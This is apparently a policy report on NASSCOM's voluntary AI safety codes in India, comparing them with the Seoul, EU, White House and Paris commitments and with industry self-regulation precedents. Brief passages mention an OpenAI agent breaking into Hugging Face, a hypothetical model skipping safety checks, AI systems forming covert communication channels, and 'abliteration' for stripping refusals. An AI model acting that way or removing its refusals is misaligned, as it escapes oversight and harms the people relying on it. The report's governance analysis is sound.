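Frontier developers made their first joint international commitments of this kind at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies agreed to assess their models throughout development, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks enough (Computer Weekly, *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*). *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024) lists Microsoft and IBM among these companies, and both had helped NASSCOM write its Resource Kit. The Playbook that NASSCOM published six months later set no thresholds, although at least two NASSCOM members had already promised to set their own.

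India hosted its own summit in February 2026, and the government announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Fortune (2026) called them "a pair of safety commitments", which overstates their focus on safety. Under the first, companies will gather evidence on how people use AI, to help governments make policy on matters such as jobs (Global Government Forum, *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*). The second concerns testing how models perform in different languages and settings.

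Neither commitment, as these accounts describe it, covers weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Testing in more languages could still help a little, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in a language its developer tested less. But a company would discover this only by including dangerous requests in its Tamil or Marathi tests, not by testing whether the model gives farmers good advice.

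On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It has four main parts. Each company should track its models' abilities in sensitive areas such as biology and be able to block cyberattacks by its models. A dedicated team should run these controls, an outside auditor should check them, and an independent committee of the board should oversee the work. Deutscher notes that the companies were already doing several of these things. She mentions no level of danger at which a company must stop, so the accord appears weaker on that point than the Seoul promises.

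Indian executives debated the accord within days. Business Standard's *Industry experts call for India-specific AI safety rules, not US model* (2026) reports that most of those interviewed wanted India to write its own commitment. Soumen Mandal, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, suggested it cover testing before deployment, independent audits, reports of serious problems, and named people responsible for AI risks. This would improve considerably on NASSCOM's codes, although he did not specify which dangers to test for or what result should stop a release. Amit Khanna of the consultancy Grant Thornton Bharat thought India should focus on whether AI works reliably in the country's many languages, since Indian companies mostly build applications.

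Srikanth Velamakanni, NASSCOM's chair, told the Press Trust of India that safety "must stay ahead of capability to prevent catastrophic risks" and that voluntary measures would not be enough. No NASSCOM code contains a statement this direct. Rediff's *Why India Needs A Unique AI Safety Framework* (2026) summarises the same interviews and lists large cyberattacks and attacks on critical infrastructure among India's top concerns, alongside deepfakes and fraud. Velamakanni's remarks are better evidence of his own views than of NASSCOM's policy, because a trade association's chair can say things in an interview that its members have not agreed to put in a code.

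Six weeks after the American accord, nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Call. The text, published as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), names cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The developers promised to disclose their models' abilities and known risks. They also promised to be able to shut down any model they control, including models still in training or used only by their own staff, which would cover an accident like the one in July.

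Much of the rest is less firm. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate", and governments and companies will only explore whether they need a new way to cooperate on incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA complained the Call is too weak.

### Who signed

| Commitment | Companies that signed | Indian IT services firms |
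|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 at the summit, including Microsoft and IBM | None |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | 21, including Microsoft and IBM, plus xAI for the safety chapter only | None |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Frontier developers and Indian AI companies | None named in press accounts |
| White House accord, September 2026 | 6, all American | None |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 9, including Microsoft | None |

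The Indian IT services firms' absence from these commitments is partly explained by whom the commitments were meant for. The White House invited American companies, and the Seoul and Paris commitments were mainly for developers of frontier models. Wipro's signature on the Seoul list would have meant little, because Wipro does not develop such models.

Indian companies signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026) quotes the IT minister naming Sarvam, Soket and two others, apparently BharatGen and Gnani.ai. All four develop AI models or voice systems. The minister named none of the big services firms, although the first commitment concerns the use of AI at work, on which TCS and Infosys presumably have more evidence than almost anyone else.

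The EU's list also includes companies that are not frontier laboratories. ServiceNow sells software for running office processes, LINAGORA is a French open-source software company, and Fastweb is an Italian telecoms operator. They signed as providers of general-purpose models. The safety chapter places duties only on providers of the most advanced models, but other providers may sign it too, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. An Indian firm that provides its own general-purpose model could do the same.

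### The NASSCOM codes and the EU chapter side by side

The table puts the same five questions to NASSCOM's codes and to a framework that follows the EU chapter.

| Question | Resource Kit (2022) | Generative AI guidelines (2023) | Developer's Playbook (2024) | EU safety chapter (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it name dangerous capabilities or severe outcomes? | No | Partly: cyberattacks and large-scale disruption | Yes: weapons of mass destruction, in a prompt on training data | Yes: four dangers, including loss of control |
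| Does it require tests for them? | No | No | No: red teaming in general terms | Yes |
| Does it set a point at which work stops? | Partly: a high score may end a project | None reported | No | Yes, though each developer chooses its own |
| Does it give someone authority to stop? | No | No | No: a kill switch, but nobody named to use it | Partly: clear responsibility for risk, and staff may challenge decisions |
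| Does it require outside reporting or checking? | No | Partly: public disclosure, with exceptions | No: internal review is enough | Yes: serious incidents, and outside experts in some cases |

The widest gap is in the second and third rows. A developer can meet the Playbook's only requirement on weapons by filtering its training data, without ever learning whether the finished model is dangerous. The EU chapter requires the developer to find out whether the model is dangerous and to decide beforehand how it will respond to the findings.

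The gap in authority to stop is narrower than one might expect. DSCI's policy template, with its approval committee, comes fairly close to the EU chapter, because clear responsibility for managing a risk does not necessarily include a veto over the chief executive.

### Is the comparison unfair?

Indian IT firms mostly deploy models that other companies have trained, so judging them by rules for OpenAI may seem unreasonable. Similarly, analysts interviewed for CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) said that India as a whole is not yet advancing the frontier of AI, so they saw wider adoption and its consequences as the more immediate concern.

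The numbers support them. The EU chapter places its duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Training takes roughly six operations for each of the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and each token (a word or part of a word) that it reads. If the bank's agent has 70 billion parameters, and the firm trains it three times over on 200,000 complaints of 300 tokens each, the fine-tuning takes

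6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.8 × 10⁸) ≈ 7.6 × 10¹⁹ operations.

That is about 130,000 times less than the EU's threshold. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original, and the firm in Hyderabad would fall far below that level. Having fifty services firms repeat the same biology tests on the same model would also be wasteful. The objection is therefore largely right about testing, and the main duty to test belongs to the original developer.

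This argument is much weaker as a defence of NASSCOM. Microsoft is a member, and its Frontier Governance Framework of 2025 covers weapons, cyberattacks and highly autonomous AI. But Microsoft could follow NASSCOM's codes without keeping any of the promises in that framework. A code with one part for developers and another for deployers would solve the problem. The signatories of the Paris Call accepted this principle when they agreed that everyone in the AI industry should be accountable according to their role.

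The contents of the deployers' part should depend on how much damage a deployer can do, and the large Indian firms can do quite a lot.

### Access to banks and infrastructure

IT services firms control access to other companies' systems. In August 2023 hackers broke into the systems of Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products. In a lawsuit two years later, Clorox alleged that the hackers had phoned a help desk run by Cognizant and that its staff had given them passwords without checking who they were. Clorox put the damage at $380 million. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow help-desk service and had neglected its own security.

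Whoever was right, the alleged attacker needed only a telephone and the ability to sound convincing. A criminal using AI to imitate voices could make the same call to a thousand help desks in an afternoon.

The danger grows when many clients rely on one supplier. Suppose forty banks each have a 1% chance of a serious breach in any year. If the breaches are independent, the chance that all forty banks suffer one in the same year is practically zero. If one supplier's account opens all forty systems, and an attacker has a 1% chance of stealing it that year, the chance of forty breaches at once is 1%. The average number of breached banks is 0.4 a year in both cases, but a country can cope with one closed bank much more easily than with forty.

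The same firms are unusually well placed to prevent this. Infosys maintains Finacle and could protect every bank using it with a single fix. A supplier can also limit each engineer and AI agent to accessing one client at a time. This is somewhat less convenient, and a client might not notice the benefit because its own chance of a breach stays much the same.

### Agents at scale

When a firm builds agents for two hundred clients on the same model, all the agents share that model's hidden faults. If the model has learned to skip a safety check when short of time, it may do so at an insurer in Ohio and a power company in Gujarat in the same week. Each client would see only one odd event and would probably blame it on a bug.

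Only the supplier and the model's developer can see the pattern across clients, and the developer may lack access to the clients' records. Infosys's central register of incidents could therefore provide early warning well beyond the company itself. The signatories of the Paris Call want companies to alert each other rapidly to "AI control incidents" and other early signs of serious harm. Indian services firms could contribute many such reports if their contracts allowed it.

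### Open-weight models and models of their own

Adapting an open-weight model is cheap. In 2025 Fractal, which Velamakanni runs, released Fathom-R1-14B, a mathematics model made by further training a Chinese open-weight model. Fractal put the cost of that training at $499. Nothing suggests that its model is dangerous, but somebody with other aims could spend the same sum on removing a model's refusals. The Paris signatories mention one technique for this, "abliteration", which involves editing the weights so that the model stops declining requests.

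A services firm is more likely to weaken a model's refusals by accident, as the firm in Hyderabad might have done when it trained the complaints agent. It could check for this by giving the model a few hundred dangerous requests before and after fine-tuning. If the original refused 98% of them and the new version refuses 80%, the fine-tuning has weakened the refusals. A competent engineer could run this test in an afternoon without knowing any biology, since it only requires counting refusals.

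Some of the firms also train models from scratch. Tech Mahindra built one for Hindi and its dialects, and Infosys has small models for banking and IT operations. These are far from the frontier. Training even a 70-billion-parameter model on two trillion tokens would take about 8.4 × 10²³ operations, a twelfth of the EU's threshold for the most advanced models. That would still exceed the lower threshold of 10²³, at which CSET says providers take on transparency and copyright duties in the EU. A NASSCOM code could adopt a similar lower tier with lighter duties.

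### Data centres

TCS also has a new data centre business, HyperVault. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to become its first customer, starting with 100 megawatts of capacity, which could grow to a gigawatt.

As a rough estimate, if each AI chip uses two kilowatts, including cooling, 100 megawatts will run 50,000 of them. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40% utilization it averages 4 × 10¹⁴. Together the chips would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 500,000 seconds, or just under six days. OpenAI could therefore train a frontier model at the site, though the company may well use it only to answer customers' questions.

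A data centre's tenant decides what to train, but the owner controls the doors, the power supply and much of the network. The owner can therefore make a model's weights harder to steal and help to cut off a model that has escaped its operator's control. It can also find out who wants to rent 50,000 chips, and why, before it agrees. NASSCOM's codes contain no advice for a member in this position.

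### Partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic

The large firms have formed close ties with the frontier developers in 2026. In February, Infosys announced a collaboration with Anthropic to build agents for telecoms companies and other regulated industries. TCS and HCLTech followed some months later.

These deals bring some protection. Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to use their models for weapons or cyberattacks, and they can cut off an account that breaks the rules, which no one can do with a downloaded model. A services firm that builds on Claude also benefits from whatever safety work Anthropic has done. This protection is the strongest argument that Indian firms can leave catastrophic risk to others, but it depends on the developer's safeguards continuing to work.

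Few of the safety terms are public. The published accounts of HCLTech's partnership with Anthropic do not mention a right for HCLTech to see the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, or a duty on either company to warn the other about an agent's near miss. The contracts may contain such terms. If they do, publishing them would take little effort and would let smaller firms copy them.

The partnerships also give the Indian firms a new reason to keep quiet about safety concerns. The managers of HCLTech's planned Anthropic unit will presumably have sales targets, and an engineer there who thinks the latest Claude model is unsafe for a client's power grid would be arguing against the unit's only product. TCS has OpenAI as a tenant and Anthropic as a supplier, so it can at least compare the two and move work from one to the other if either refuses to answer its questions.

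## Voluntary codes or binding rules: the arguments and the record

No Indian law obliges a company to follow NASSCOM's codes. NASSCOM has urged the government to keep AI rules light, and the government has largely agreed. Some people in the industry think this is a mistake for the most capable models. The disagreement is partly about India's place in the AI business and partly about whether companies that write their own rules go on to behave any better, which researchers have studied for decades.

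### What NASSCOM asked for

In February 2024 NASSCOM held a closed-door workshop for officials on reducing harm to users from AI, focusing on deepfakes and other synthetic media, according to its policy newsletter for March 2024. Three days later MeitY issued an advisory that told online platforms to get the government's permission before offering Indians under-tested AI models. This was probably the closest India has come to requiring approval before a release. Companies objected, and within two weeks MeitY replaced the advisory with a milder version. It said platforms should warn users that a model's output may be wrong and label possible deepfakes, according to the law firm AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026).

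A government subcommittee published a draft report on AI governance in January 2025, and NASSCOM posted its feedback on 4 March, according to NASSCOM's list of submissions. Ashish Aggarwal of NASSCOM told a conference that spring that the association's approach was for developers and deployers to comply with the laws that already protect users, and that the government should look for uses of AI where those laws or their enforcement fall short.

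NASSCOM described several narrower requests in its May 2025 newsletter. It had convened a roundtable on copyright, attended by OpenAI, Meta, TCS and Infosys among others, where companies said they could not license every work they needed for training. They discussed an explicit exception for text and data mining as one solution. NASSCOM told the patent office that inventors should have to describe their training data but not disclose all of it. It also commented on a bill to protect gig workers in the state of Telangana. It wanted the bill's duties on automated monitoring and decisions to fit the platforms' business models, and it asked the state to remove criminal liability.

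NASSCOM was wary even of self-regulation when the details were demanding. When India's standards body drafted self-governance principles for online shops, NASSCOM questioned whether a platform could practically verify millions of listings written by other sellers. That objection may well have been right, but a serious AI safety code would consist largely of duties to verify things, and a trade association's first instinct is to ask how much such duties will cost its members.

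DSCI was somewhat more open to rules. In the *Summary* of its comments on the draft report, it recommended stricter oversight of high-risk uses and incentives for developers to evaluate safety thoroughly before deployment. It wanted companies to report AI incidents voluntarily, without fear of punishment, and wanted any public record to hide who had reported them. It also advised the government to treat AI incidents, which it associated with bias, misinformation and ethical concerns, separately from cyber security incidents. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by an OpenAI agent would be hard to classify this way because it was clearly both an AI incident and a cyber security incident.

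Neither DSCI's summary nor NASSCOM's newsletter mentions weapons, loss of control or models too dangerous to release. Velamakanni said in 2026 that voluntary measures would not be enough. That view would therefore be a real departure if NASSCOM adopted it as policy.

### What MeitY took up

Two days after the ministry published its guidelines in November 2025, NASSCOM called them "in effect, an operationalisation" of the model that the industry had "consistently proposed" (The Week's *AI Governance Guidelines balanced, innovation-centred* (2025)). The similarities are easy to find in MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025):

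| Subject | NASSCOM or DSCI | MeitY's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| New AI law | Use existing laws and look for gaps | No separate law for now; targeted amendments |
| Training on copyrighted work | Companies discussed an exception for text and data mining | A balanced approach that allows it and protects copyright holders |
| Incident reports | Voluntary, unpunished, identities protected | A national database, with confidential reports and no penalties |
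| High-risk uses | Stricter oversight (DSCI) | Extra duties possible for sensitive uses |
| Loss of control | Not mentioned | Named as a risk |

It is harder to know how much of this NASSCOM caused, because the draft drew more than 2,500 submissions, by Khaitan & Co's count, and Amlan Mohanty, a lead author of the final text, already favoured self-regulation. He told the German broadcaster DW that India's approach gives developers more freedom than the EU's AI Act, which imposes detailed obligations.

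The government went further than the industry on the issue in the last row. MeitY's committee warned that advanced AI systems might create covert ways to communicate with one another and cause "disruptive loss of control". It recommended human checks at critical decision points, and circuit breakers and built-in limits where people are too slow to help, as in high-speed share trading.

The committee expects a good deal from voluntary measures and wants companies to adopt them, publish transparency reports and give the public a way to complain. In return, the government may offer companies public recognition, money, technical help, and "sandboxes" for trying out new technology with some legal immunity. As the industry matures, the government may turn some baseline measures into requirements for sector regulators to enforce. In the long term, it may also draft new laws as risks and capabilities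 emerge. A company that ignores a voluntary measure today therefore risks having to follow it later.

The committee wants India to base its risk assessment on empirical evidence of harm. This is sensible for biased lending or deepfakes, which harm enough people to measure, but evidence of a catastrophe would come too late to be useful. The committee's own recommendation to rehearse future scenarios is a better basis for rules on dangerous models.

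The government sometimes describes the guidelines as stronger than they are. A December 2025 release said that they "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems" (Press Information Bureau, 2025). But AZB & Partners still listed them as advisory in July 2026, so any restriction has to come from a sector regulator acting under its own laws. MeitY's committee noted that India has no lead regulator for emerging technologies. If the engineers in Hyderabad discovered that the model in their complaints agent was good at hacking, the central bank could give orders to the bank using the agent, but it is unclear who in India could give orders about the model.

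Some binding rules exist. Since February 2025 the securities regulator, SEBI, has made the firms it regulates responsible for the AI they use, including tools they buy, and liable to investors for the results of relying on it. Since February 2026 platforms have had to label realistic AI-generated media and remove unlawful content within three hours of an official order. SEBI responded to Mythos only with advice, suggesting that firms include the capabilities of AI models among the scenarios in their risk assessments.

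### The case for a regulator with power

NASSCOM praised the guidelines for choosing "coordination over control", according to Lokmat Times' *India’s AI guidelines favour coordination over control* (2025). Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of the AI testing company AiEnsured, considers coordination alone inadequate. He told Business Standard in September 2026 that an industry body without real authority functions "more as a coordination forum than a governance mechanism". For high-risk and frontier AI, he wants an independent regulator that can demand tests, investigate incidents, order fixes and delay releases. He would leave lower-risk uses to voluntary standards and accepts that industry bodies can develop useful benchmarks and red-teaming methods.

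Padmanabhuni works in AI testing, so he has a commercial reason to want more of it. But his description fits NASSCOM, which has none of the four powers he lists. Coordination was enough in the Satyam case, where rivals could see who was complying, but they would not see a company skip a test for dangerous capabilities.

In *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (Business Standard, 2026), Lalitagauri Kulkarni asks whether governments should license access to the most powerful systems. She points to the American export controls of June, which led Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards and monitoring within two weeks. By doing so, it regained permission to supply more than 100 trusted US organisations.

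India has much less power over Anthropic or OpenAI than the United States does. An Indian regulator could keep a model off the Indian market, which is large enough to give the regulator some leverage. But it could not stop a criminal abroad from using the model against an Indian bank, or recall an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. It would also need staff who could tell a thorough test from a superficial one. Kulkarni therefore puts the ability to assess models first, which seems right, because officials need that ability to decide which releases to delay.

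### The case for rules at deployment

Chetan Mangalwedhe, founder of TalentiFi-X, told Business Standard that India is "overwhelmingly a deployer of others' models, not a frontier trainer". A general AI law could therefore burden start-ups and global capability centres without reaching the developers who create the greatest dangers. He wants regulation to stay voluntary for models and become binding where organisations use them, particularly in hiring, credit, insurance and public services. He and Padmanabhuni both think India needs the ability to test AI independently more than it needs another set of principles.

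The Internet Governance Project's *India's report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025), a set of comments to MeitY from an American research group, questions whether AI is a special case. The group argues that machine learning has sorted spam and translated text for decades, and that many of the worries about it apply to digital technology in general. This is a fair point about bias and privacy, but it became weaker for severe misuse once Anthropic had announced Mythos.

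Mangalwedhe's argument has the advantage of placing duties on companies that Indian regulators can reach. But his four areas are ones in which AI may treat individuals unfairly, so rules for them would not necessarily require anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities.

He says his answer would change if an Indian laboratory trained a model at frontier scale, or if a system deployed in India caused systemic harm, for instance to critical infrastructure. The second condition would come too late for a catastrophe. The first may not be far off. MeitY's committee reports that India is building a secure cluster of 3,000 next-generation chips for government and strategic purposes. If each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the cluster would reach the EU's threshold for the most advanced models in

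10²⁵ ÷ (3,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 8.3 million seconds, or about 96 days.

The leading models of 2026 probably took far more computing than that, so this would not put India at the frontier, but it would still make a purely voluntary regime for Indian models look out of date.

The two positions differ less than they appear to, because a rule on deployment can also affect how a model is developed. SEBI already holds a stockbroker responsible for AI it has bought, which gives the broker a reason to question the supplier. A regulator could also require banks, hospitals and power companies to use only models whose developers have shown them the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. That rule would bind the Indian deployer, and the foreign developer would have to run the tests or lose the customer. Mangalwedhe's list of sectors would need to include infrastructure before any harm occurred, and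 Padmanabhuni's regulator would still have to judge whether the tests were adequate.

### Responsible Care

Both men are predicting how companies will behave, and other industries provide some evidence. The best-known study concerns Responsible Care, a programme the American chemical industry started in 1989. Public trust in the industry had collapsed during the 1980s, mainly because of the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, which killed thousands.

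The industry's trade association made the programme a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, but the codes did not specify how far a company must cut its pollution. Each company chose its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent in a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender but never had.

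Andrew King and Michael Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme worked. It compared members with chemical companies that had not joined, using the reports of toxic emissions that American law requires from each plant. The data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, including years before the programme began. The programme had 130 members in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

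King and Lenox divided the pounds of each chemical by the smallest spill the law treats as an emergency, because some chemicals are far more poisonous than others. That limit is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so ten pounds of arsenic score 10, while 20,000 pounds of the alcohol score only 4. They then calculated how much pollution to expect from each plant, given its size and branch of the industry, and measured how far the plant was above or below that figure.

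Members were dirtier than comparable non-members in 1990, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly afterwards. A second method, which compared each company with its own record over time, showed no significant difference. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but more confident that it had not made members improve faster than non-members. They also considered innocent explanations, such as that members might have reported their emissions more honestly and so looked worse at the start.

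The industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period. A comparison group showed that Responsible Care had not been a success, though a trade association looking only at the fall in emissions could have called it one. NASSCOM's surveys have no comparison group, so even a large rise in "mature" practices would not show whether its codes had caused it.

King and Lenox's explanation is that polluters could use membership as a kind of insurance. A polluter could join, benefit from the programme's good name and carry on much as before, because outsiders could not easily tell members apart. *Policing Pollution* (1994), an Australian report, had also found collective action problems in Responsible Care. The members shared a reputation, so each had a reason to let others do the expensive work of protecting it. NASSCOM's members have the same incentive, and their association demands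 less of them than the chemical association did, since it does not even require them to file a report on themselves.

### What outside checks changed

The chemical industry eventually added some of what was missing. An industry representative told the Duke Chronicle that by 2002 the industry had replaced its codes with a new management system and introduced a compulsory security programme with outside verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business), King describes a system for helping and disciplining members that fell short. He reports that later research found members more likely than before to have management systems that were reducing toxic waste.

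This evidence is encouraging but weaker than the original study's. The industry changed several things at once, including the programme's leadership, so the effect of outside checks is hard to isolate. King also believed his own work had helped bring about the improvements he described, though he says only that the newer research "seems to suggest" a benefit.

The American nuclear industry is a clearer example of sanctions at work. Plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect plants and raise standards. King and Lenox cite a 1994 study by Joseph Rees, who concluded that INPO had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. INPO had a government regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Twice, INPO disclosed its assessment of a plant to the commission, which could then inspect the plant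 itself. In one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

INPO had other advantages. It dealt with few companies, and they competed less fiercely than IT services firms do because the government regulated the electricity business. NASSCOM has thousands of members, and several of them bid for the same contracts. But far fewer members could do catastrophic damage. NASSCOM could start with the dozen or so that train large models, run many banks' systems or own data centres big enough for frontier training.

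### DSCI's beginnings

India's software industry has turned to self-regulation before. In 2005 police in Pune arrested call-centre workers accused of taking several hundred thousand dollars from the accounts of Citibank's American customers, and a British tabloid reported that it had bought customers' bank details from a call-centre worker in Delhi. Foreign clients began to ask whether their data were safe in a country without a general data protection law. NASSCOM responded by creating a self-regulatory body, DSCI, which started work in 2008. DSCI's chief executive explains in The Core's *Cybersecurity Strategies for India with Vinayak Godse* (2024) that it was set up as a separate company because NASSCOM thought security needed dedicated attention.

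DSCI later published security and privacy frameworks. A company that follows the privacy framework identifies what personal data it holds and where they go, puts someone in charge of them, keeps track of the laws and contracts that apply, limits access, trains its staff and prepares for breaches. Like the chemical industry's codes, these instructions cover management and set no standard for results. DSCI also trained assessors to check companies against its frameworks. But nobody appears to have published the comparison King and Lenox would want, between breaches at companies that adopted the frameworks and breaches at similar companies that did not. Clients kept sending work to India, which suggests that DSCI and the firms reassured them, but this doesn't show that the clients were safer.

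Godse credits regulators with much of the progress in cyber security. He told The Core that banks and other financial companies had become more mature because the central bank had taken up the subject, and that insurers and capital markets were catching up for the same reason. He heads an industry body and worries that hasty policies could set the country back, so his account is good evidence that binding rules can change what Indian companies do about a technical risk.

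DSCI's history also helps explain why NASSCOM acted firmly on data theft but has said so little about weapons. Jennifer Nash, who studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, found that associations acted as regulators only in industries that the public and government distrusted or considered inherently unsafe. Foreign banks distrusted Indian call centres in 2005, but few of them yet worry that an Indian IT firm will contribute to a catastrophe.

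### What NASSCOM could add

NASSCOM could borrow from these precedents without waiting for a law. Mohanty's *Making Self-Regulations Work* (2025), an IIT Madras discussion paper based on interviews with more than a dozen experts, recommends transparency reports, voluntary audits and monitoring by competitors. It also treats expulsion from an industry body as compatible with self-regulation, because the penalty is not legal. NASSCOM staff took part in the paper's launch and said companies needed to know exactly what any voluntary commitment covered. A commitment to test for named dangers and report the results would meet that need better than NASSCOM's current codes.

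Reporting would be the easiest addition. Suppose a hidden fault in a popular model causes a strange event at one client in 50 each year. An IT firm with 20 clients on that model would have about a 6% chance of seeing it more than once in a year. If 30 such firms pooled their reports, they could expect to see it 12 times a year. The reports could stay confidential, as DSCI wants, provided that NASSCOM or DSCI published the name of the model and a description of the fault. Companies would also need a shared definition of an incident. *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India*, another IIT Madras paper, attributes inefficient reporting to the lack of a standard classification of AI risks.

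Pooled reports would also begin to fill a gap in the evidence. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law made every large plant publish its emissions. They avoided using accidents, which are too rare to be a good measure of a single company. AI catastrophes are even rarer, so an auditor would have to measure more common things, such as how many dangerous requests a model refuses after fine-tuning, how many agents have access they do not need, and how quickly a firm can switch an agent off. Participants in NASSCOM's consultation with the UN human rights office in June 2026 discussed audits and impact assessments, according to Prokerala, so the association is already familiar with the idea.

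Expulsion is more difficult. A company that cares only about money will follow a code if the chance of detection multiplied by the cost of punishment exceeds the cost of compliance. Suppose compliance costs a firm 10 million rupees a year and NASSCOM audits one member in five. Expulsion must then cost the firm more than 50 million rupees to deter it, and losing NASSCOM's conferences and lobbying probably would not cost a large exporter that much. NASSCOM would also lose the expelled member's fee, and a council made up mostly of other members would make the decision. If they punished a competitor, they might face trouble under competition law, a problem that King and Lenox mention in the American case. An independent panel would be more credible and probably safer legally.

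The government could make expulsion matter by following Mohanty's suggestion that it give public contracts and funding only to companies that have adopted a recognised code. If a firm earned 200 million rupees a year in profit from government work, the threat of losing that profit would outweigh the 10 million rupee cost of compliance even if NASSCOM audited only one member in ten. NASSCOM could also report serious failures to CERT-In or to the regulator of the client's industry, as INPO did to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The AI Safety Institute could help these bodies judge the technical evidence, but it has no enforcement powers under MeitY's guidelines, so a regulator would have to be willing to act on the institute's findings.
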